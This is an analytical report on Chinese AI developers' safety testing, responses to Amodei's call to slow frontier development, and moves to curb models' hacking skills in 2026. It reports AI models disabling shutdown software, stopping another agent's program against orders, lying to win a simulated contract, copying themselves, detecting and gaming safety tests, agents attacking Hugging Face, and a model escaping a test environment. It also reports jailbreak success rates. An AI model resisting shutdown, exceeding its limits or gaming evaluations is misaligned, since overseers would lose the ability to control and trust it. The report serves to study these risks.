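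China Media Project found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that published safety tests only for publicity would have had good reason to leave this out, so the result is more credible than high scores would be.

The safeguards on DeepSeek's service may not work as well as the company claimed. Colville used a simple, well-known jailbreak on DeepSeek's website and obtained instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also gave such instructions. His test was not a controlled experiment and he gives no success rate, but the jailbreak took only minutes, and OpenAI had fixed the same weakness long before.

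DeepSeek did not make a habit of publishing safety tests after the *Nature* evaluation. Less than three months later, it released V3.2, which it described as competitive with the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests privately, but it criticised the company because a later open-weight model could be dangerous.

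### What outsiders found

Several groups have tested or graded Chinese models without the developers' help. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the Statement on Superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade leading companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 grades, no company scored above a C grade. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

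These grades partly measure disclosure, as the SemiAnalysis count does, so combining the two would partly count the same lack of disclosure twice. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no public safety framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed that part of the index. The experts commended some practices that Chinese companies follow because regulations require them, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They also noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk.

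The index also uses some direct tests, including HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks from Stanford. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used scores from 3 November 2025. A perfect score is 1. The last column covers HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks, which measures how a model handles harmful requests.

| Model | Developer | Average | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 |
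| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

R1 scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on the other four tests, about as well as the American models, so nearly all of its shortfall comes from HarmBench. Grok-4, an American model, did worse on both measures, so it is hard to treat weak safeguards as a Chinese trait. The two rows are missing because Stanford's researchers had not run the tests, so a lack of published results isn't always the developer's doing.

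The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the US Commerce Department, evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025. When its testers made harmful requests using publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied in 95 to 100% of tests and American models in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, without DeepSeek's risk control system. Many businesses run the models this way, but it is a harsher test than one of DeepSeek's own service.

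CAISI's finding calls for some caution because CAISI is part of the US government, which wants buyers to choose American models. The Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". However, DeepSeek itself published an unflattering jailbreak figure that is consistent with CAISI's finding, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on a model with open weights.

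By 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models. An article on Just Security, an American site about law and national security, describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak. The report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 combines CAISI's own tests with results reported by Z.ai, and Z.ai's results may measure ability more than safety.

The UK AI Security Institute took part in a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026. The testers found its hacking ability significantly below that of the newest American models, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). That survey, published on a financial news site, gives no scores, though Moonshot has published its own cyber scores. The finding is reassuring about the model but not about the company, since a model can be less dangerous simply because its developer had fewer chips.

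In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI published an assessment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a model DeepSeek released on 17 October. Fangcun describes itself as an independent third party, and its core members come from Tsinghua. It used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

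Fangcun ran 34 evaluations to test whether the model, acting as an agent, would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or try to influence people improperly. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including scenarios that gave it an incentive to use blackmail.

The model did worse on shutdown tests, disabling the shutdown software in 39% of them when warned that a shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model's drive to finish a job could still override caution.

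The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model nearly always obeys a clear order to allow a shutdown but is much less reliable without one. A company deploying it could reduce the danger by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, but only if it knew about the problem, so it would have been useful for DeepSeek to publish this result at launch. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

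Tests like Fangcun's were already fairly common in research papers, but Chinese groups had rarely published them as assessments of a named new product. Reuters examined more than 200 documents for an investigation of Chinese agents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed at their limits. In one, agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business contract. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, and Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own.

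Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, so its results may not reflect normal use. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found the same problem in several Chinese models. It gave them fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and looked for signs that they had detected the fiction. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this measure, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro described the scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional, according to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

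This affects American models too, and it weakens any argument based on published scores. A developer could publish full results in good faith and still be wrong about how its model behaves with customers.

### The scientists' statements beside the companies' disclosures

The scientists had no mandate to promise that companies would publish their tests, and the statements they signed don't really call for it. The Venice statement called for developers to prove to their own regulators that a model would not cross the red lines, which a company could do without publishing anything. The Shanghai statement called on governments to require evaluations. A company that publishes few tests could therefore have done everything the scientists asked, although nothing suggests that any company has.

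In December 2024, the companies themselves came closer to promising to publish safety tests when they pledged to disclose safety measures and describe their models' limits and risks. But DeepSeek's general account of its evaluations would arguably satisfy that pledge, even though SemiAnalysis would not count it as a published test.

The statements were a poor guide to which safety tests companies would publish. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and Li Hang of ByteDance signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, but by October 2026 their companies had not published tests for all the main dangers. Z.ai did take steps in the direction its executives' signatures suggested. It published scores for GLM-5.3 on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights during two weeks of further safety evaluation with security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.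 Yet DeepSeek, none of whose staff signed a dialogue statement, published the evaluation in *Nature*. A proper comparison of the signers' companies with the rest would need figures for each company that don't depend on how it names its models.

Scientists influenced DeepSeek's disclosure in the *Nature* case through peer review rather than a statement on AI risk. A journal can refuse to publish a paper, and DeepSeek evidently wanted publication enough to add the missing safety results. The scientists who signed the dialogues' statements had no comparable leverage. When DeepSeek released V3.2 without going through a journal first, the safety results were missing again.

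Missing test results don't show that a company is careless. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40 companies are careful and 60 are careless. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that only a fifth of the careful companies publish test results before launch, because customers don't ask for them and regulators want different tests, and that a twentieth of the careless ones do. Then 32 careful and 57 careless companies publish nothing. The careful ones make up 36% of that group, barely below their 40% share of all companies. Of the 11 companies that do publish, eight are careful, or 73%.

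A company's silence would be stronger evidence of carelessness if companies normally published their safety tests. If half of the careful companies published, only 20 of them would be silent, alongside the same 57 careless ones, and the chance that a silent company is careful would fall to 26%.

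## Chinese reactions to the American call to slow down, September to December 2026

Scientists and companies in China rarely respond to the same text, so their views are hard to compare. The scientists sign statements that most companies never mention, while the companies sign pledges drafted by a ministry's research institute. But in autumn 2026 both responded when the head of an American AI company called for slower development of the strongest models. So did Chinese officials and state newspapers.

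### What Amodei proposed

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of the next generation of AI, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

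His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting evaluators confirm it, rather than halting training.

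In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a letter calling on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter is a poor test of opinion inside Chinese companies, because a Chinese engineer had little reason to petition Washington and could have got into trouble for doing so.

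Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. According to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he would ban sales to China of high-performance AI chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of computing power in foreign data centres, the theft of model weights, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He thought these steps could greatly widen the American lead within three to five years. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his wish for democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible".

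His company, Anthropic, had already argued for tight export controls and called the existing ones "incredibly successful". The essay therefore gave Chinese readers two proposals from a company that competes with Chinese developers, one to make AI development safer and one to keep China behind.

### The state rejects the proposal and names the same risk

The foreign ministry, which speaks only for the Chinese state, replied on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day the ministry added that a few countries or companies could not find a workable solution by themselves.

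The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry treated one executive's essay as evidence of what his government wanted, much as one might treat a professor's statement as evidence of a company's plans. It was half right, because the Trump administration did restrict sales of the most advanced chips, as Amodei wished. But President Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

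State newspapers focused on motives. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper group, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, described support for Amodei from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

Global Times made a better argument in a longer report. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and hoped to raise 100 billion dollars, had bought enormous amounts of computing power for the coming decade, and had not slowed its own work. The newspaper reasoned that a company that truly believed development should slow down would act accordingly. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies could absorb the cost of stricter tests and audits, while smaller ones would struggle.

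This argument fairly applies the costly-signal test to an American company. Anthropic's immediate commitment in September was to let evaluators in, which is probably a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. But the argument is about Anthropic's sincerity, and a company that stands to gain from a warning can still be right about the danger.

On the same Monday, Chinese authorities published a revised AI safety governance framework. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that the possibility of its speed and direction escaping human control "demands attention and vigilance". A standards body could hardly have written it in two days, so its drafters had almost certainly reached this view before they could read Amodei's essay. The framework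 is therefore better evidence of how officials see the risk than anything the ministries said about him.

It also fits earlier official statements. According to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework's first version, in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and a year later the drafters added the possibility of a sudden leap in its intelligence. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a business audience in Dalian that people could not ignore the growing risk of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

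Beijing took Amodei's main worry seriously, though someone who read only Guo's reply might have concluded otherwise. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement, said in the Channel NewsAsia article that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

### An engineer, 16 new models and Huawei's chairman

An engineer at the frontier developer DeepSeek, who had worked on its V4.1 models, rejected the call because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by NDTV Profit. He did not appear to have authority to speak for DeepSeek, and he may not have known what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought.

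His reason concerned access to the technology, so we can't infer from it whether he considers the strongest models dangerous. It had some basis. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. He also had grounds for resentment, since in February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. An engineer who distrusts Anthropic may still work for a company that is willing to hold back a dangerous model. DeepSeek published its release policy on 3 December.

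Nikkei reported that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, while Amodei was urging everyone to slow down. NDTV Profit takes this as a sign that Chinese companies have little interest in slowing down.

The number is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies plan and train their models months ahead, so most of the 16 were probably nearly finished when Amodei published his essay. It also isn't clear that 16 is high. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from the nine developers since 2021, an average of about 12 or 13 a month, and the rate in 2026 was presumably higher than that. The two counts may treat small variants differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Chinese companies sped up in defiance of the call. A fairer test would be whether they started fewer large training runs afterwards, which outsiders can't observe.

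Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, was the most senior business figure to respond. That week he told reporters in Shanghai that American developers have far more computing power, so they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel it too, he said (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). He added that the industry should balance development against risk.

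Xu hedged almost every sentence, but others dropped some of the hedging when they retold what he said. In the New York Post's version, Chinese researchers *must* go faster. ifeng's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese account from October, says that catching up is the developers' top priority and that they will naturally come to share the Americans' judgement once they are advanced enough.

Huawei is not one of the nine frontier developers, though it signed the domestic safety pledge of December 2024. It makes AI chips and is Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, so it profits when developers build faster. That gives Xu a commercial reason for his conclusion, much as critics said Amodei had for his.

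His premise has independent support. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. But it can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August, so at least one Chinese model had shown something close to the behaviour that alarmed the Americans. Chinese developers can also learn from American incident reports that systems can escape, without building one that does.

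Xu's remark is more direct evidence than the engineer's on whether the scientists speak for the companies. Xu chairs one of China's largest technology companies, and two years after Andrew Yao's blunt warning in the same city, Xu suggested that Chinese developers perhaps could not yet perceive such risks. Years of warnings from Yao and his colleagues had evidently not made the danger feel close to Xu.

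### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore held a forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report for the state news agency, covers the hosts' speeches but not the dispute about slowing down. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the panel that discussed the dispute, and several other outlets relayed its account.

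The panel was responding to new essays that Amodei and Altman published on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Both men said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If that is right, the Global Times' charge that Anthropic had not slowed down was weaker by December, though the chip controls remained.

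Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relays what three senior Chinese figures said.

**Gao Wen** directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. He said any restrictions should apply to systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned of catastrophe from self-improving systems. His priorities at the forum are compatible with that warning, provided someone can tell in time which systems to restrict.

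Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He wanted mandatory incident reporting, and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

His aviation comparison implies stricter rules than it seems to. Regulators don't let an airline fly a new type of aircraft until it has passed their tests, and they can ground a whole fleet after an accident. Neither Chinese safety pledge contains anything so strict. But rules of that kind mostly apply when a product is about to go into service, and Amodei is partly concerned with earlier stages, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

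Xue Lan, who moderated, warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. This makes Gao's proposal to restrict only systems able to exceed their design limits much harder to carry out, because the developer or a regulator would have to recognise such a system beforehand. The same problem applies to any red lines that a company sets for itself.

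Xue nevertheless did not side with Amodei. According to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, he said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, and he emphasised models' behaviour rather than slowing their development.

Of the three, only Xue had signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) names him among the people who drafted the Beijing red lines, including the one against unapproved self-improvement. The position he took in Hong Kong doesn't contradict that red line, because a person can support a ban on one kind of system and still oppose a general slowdown. Gao and Gong had not signed any of the first four statements, so their opposition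 does not show that signers had changed their minds.

The views of Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi would be more useful, but neither Kanchwala nor Faisal quotes them. Their earlier signatures suggest some sympathy with parts of the plan. In London in April, Yao and Zhang asked for agreed thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and Zeng signed the red line on self-improvement. But the texts they signed did not ask them to accept a wider American lead.

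Other Chinese scientists were asking for safety during development without mentioning pace. In November, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the testing group Fangcun AI, said it was becoming "increasingly inadequate" to build a system first and then look for its weaknesses, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*. A developer that took his advice would probably need more time before each release.

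### How much a refusal shows

A company or scientist could have rejected Amodei's plan because of the chip controls, regardless of what they thought of the danger. Suppose that in the invented group of 40 careful and 60 careless companies, 90% of the careful ones and 95% of the careless ones reject a slowdown that comes with a ban on selling them chips. Then 36 careful and 57 careless companies refuse. Careful companies make up 39% of those that refuse and 40% of the whole group, so a refusal is almost no evidence of whether a company is careful.

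Now suppose a neutral body proposes the same slowdown without chip controls, and 30% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones refuse. That gives 12 careful and 48 careless refusals, so the chance that a refusing company is careful falls to 20%. An observer could then learn a good deal from a refusal.

The foreign ministry rebuked Amodei before Xu met the press and more than two months before the Hong Kong panel. Prudent Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party, as Logogram notes, and a professor or executive who endorsed the American plan after the rebuke would have been taking the other side in a diplomatic quarrel. The answers from officials, companies and scientists are therefore not independent of one another. The later speakers may have been sincere, but they would probably have avoided openly supporting Amodei even if they had agreed with him.

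The more informative remarks went beyond what the official line required. Gong called for mandatory incident reports, and Xue said that developers may not understand their own models' limits, though neither point was needed to oppose Amodei. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre led by the dialogue signer Fu Ying, was similarly measured. He told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but would become competition policy if they were ultimately judged by whether they slowed Chinese AI. In his view, the two sides agree that safety is needed but disagree about who writes the safety rules and how safety relates to development.

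It helps to take the American proposals apart, since Chinese speakers did not treat every element alike.

| Element of the American proposals | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Slow the growth of capabilities | Gao opposed it; Xue did not favour it; Xu suggested speeding up |
| Put outside evaluators inside companies | Beijing has not proposed this, and relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing |
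| Prevent full recursive self-improvement | Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals; the revised framework names the risk |
| Report incidents | Gong wants it to be mandatory |
| Keep advanced chips from China | The Global Times and the analysts it interviewed attacked it as containment |
| Coordinate with the other government | China Daily and Sun supported talks, while objecting to American terms |

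The rows on self-improvement and incident reports show overlap between the American proposals and what the Chinese scientists want, but neither row includes a company. Xu did not discuss particular measures in the remarks that Stan quotes, and the DeepSeek engineer objected to the companies behind the plan.

The chip controls don't fully explain the companies' reactions. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines did not include chip controls, yet Z.ai was the only one of the nine developers to sign it. Not signing is weaker than refusing, but this suggests that most of the companies would not have endorsed a slowdown even if nobody had mentioned chips.

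Talks between the governments offer a way to discuss safety separately from chips. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. By December the status of both was unclear. According to Kanchwala, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong suggested that the two sides agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. IFP wanted Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. If Beijing then required developers to report incidents, they would have to do so whether or not they shared the scientists' concern.

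### What Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down

Chinese suspicion of the plan looks more reasonable given a December analysis by ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They follow through distillation, copying efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, buying similar training data more cheaply, and reading what American researchers publish.

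If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. The article is meant to reassure Americans, but it supports Liu Dian's complaint that pacing would hurt followers as well as leaders.

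The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like. If they are roughly right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese progress even if no Chinese company had become more cautious, so slower Chinese releases would be poor evidence that the scientists had persuaded anyone. Xu's forecast is easier to check because it concerns what developers do with the abilities their models already have. He expected Chinese companies to share the Americans' worries once their models were strong enough, and in October some of them began to weaken their models' hacking skills.

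## Companies reduce hacking ability in their models, October and November 2026

Between August and mid-November 2026, four of the nine frontier developers made their strongest models less useful to hackers. Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights while it warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Moonshot and Tencent then removed hacking material from training, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship model.

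### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of July's Kimi K3, on 24 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the same base model and added much more post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model on further data and rewards it for completing practice tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

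Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with this training, although nobody had deliberately taught it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker, with the software's usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026) gives four results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

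| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. But it left K3.1 Pro slightly worse at this kind of hacking than DeepSeek's open-weight model, when it would otherwise have been better. That fits the company's stated aim of avoiding publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

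Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that ability should spread gradually so that defenders can use it too. This standard is relative, so the permitted level rises whenever a closed competitor improves. The scientists who signed the London statement had wanted agreed thresholds instead.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores when the company published them, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can test the released model, but the version that scored 90.5% exists only inside Moonshot, so outsiders will have to trust the company about the size of the cut. Moonshot did publish the comparison at launch, which Chinese developers rarely do, and the result was not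 especially flattering.

The joint American and British assessment of K3 tested it on an attack against a simulated corporate network, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The British institute warned that open models with growing hacking ability create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

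### Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai

Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November. The company limited the cybersecurity data used in training to defensive material, and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent said it recognised the potential safety risks of "advanced cyber and biological capabilities".

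Unlike Moonshot, Tencent does not seem to have published the model's scores with and without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown. On launch day, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, "in the coming days". The cards may include the scores.

Tencent also said that Hy4's biological abilities were well below the high-risk threshold it had set for itself, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. Tencent set that threshold even though it never signed the Seoul commitments, which required them. Inc. Russia reports that the developers deliberately held the biological skills down. If instead Hy4 simply wasn't good at biology, Tencent gave up nothing by staying under the threshold.

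Alibaba's step is the hardest to interpret. By 16 November it had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg list Alibaba with Moonshot and Tencent among the companies whose recent models have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones, but they report no explanation from Alibaba for keeping the weights private. Alibaba had also done this before the events of 2026, offering its September 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services.

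In August, before it opened the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems, in addition to the two-week delay already described. These measures gave defenders a head start but did not necessarily make the model weaker.

A later outside test suggests that GLM-5.3 remained very capable. A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and had seven models search for them. GLM-5.3 found 86% of the flaws per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run. The five closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, did no better than GLM-5.3, but the test did not include the strongest American models.

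### What Tencent's chief AI scientist said

A few days after the Hy4 release, Yao Shunyu told a scientific symposium in Hong Kong that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He said Chinese companies, and any others that release open models, therefore had to be responsible and serious about safety. He expected the biological risk to be harder to manage because offensive and defensive uses are harder to separate. Inc. Russia reports that he favoured a mix of open and closed models and described plans for autonomous laboratories at Tencent in which AI would run experiments from start to finish.

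Yao Shunyu's warning is better evidence of Tencent's views than a statement by Andrew Yao or Xue Lan. He leads the company's model work, though he doesn't run the company, and his warning matched what Tencent had just said and done.

He graduated from the Yao Class, so Andrew Yao may have influenced him here. He also worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent in 2025, and American laboratories had been testing models for these two dangers for years, so the influence may have come from them. He is not reported to have credited either source.

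He wasn't alone in the industry. Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba had presented a report at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen warning that AI's growing ability to design pathogens is a risk to public health. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) describes it as a safety report backed by large Chinese technology companies. Pathogen design is much closer to what these companies build than the United Nations reforms in the conference's earlier report.

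### The draft export restrictions

The most obvious explanation for the companies' restraint is a government proposal. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), published on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

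The ban would cover software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporters would need a licence. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported a spokesperson as saying that criminals or hostile groups could use the banned tools against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that the controls would help to keep AI under human control at all times. The phrase about human control echoes the 2021 norms from Xue Lan's committee, but it was standard official language by October, so it is weak evidence that the scientists shaped this draft.

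The draft is gentler on open models than the headlines suggest:

- Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt.
- Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences.
- Foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app or a paid online connection would not count as an export of the model.
- Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count.

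A developer could therefore probably publish the weights of a restricted model with little delay. The main risk would be that officials might treat a model that writes working attacks as banned technology, which an automatic licence presumably would not cover. Removing hacking data would lower that risk. Selling online access instead of releasing the weights would avoid it, which gives Alibaba a regulatory reason to keep its weights private.

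### What the dates support

| Date in 2026 | Possible cause | Company's act |
|---|---|---|
| April | London dialogue asks for testing and delayed release | |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| August | Kimi K3 escapes a British test environment | Z.ai opens GLM-5.3 after its reviews |
| 14 September | Officials publish the revised AI safety framework | |
| October | CrowdStrike reports misuse of a DeepSeek model | |
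| 16 October | Draft export restrictions | |
| 24 October | | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | | Tencent releases Hy4 |
| By 16 November | | Alibaba unveils its flagship Qwen without weights |

Z.ai acted about two months before the export draft was published, so its publication can't explain that case. Moonshot announced its model eight days after the draft, which is hardly enough time to identify where the hacking skill came from, remove data at two stages of training and train a model of nearly three trillion parameters. Tencent had 19 days, which is also very little time to change training data.

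However, companies may have known about the draft in advance. According to the ministry's questions and answers, which IT Home printed in full, officials had listened to the main companies in the affected industries before publishing it. They did not name the companies, and the draft also covers medicines and solar panels, so it isn't certain that Moonshot or Tencent was among them.

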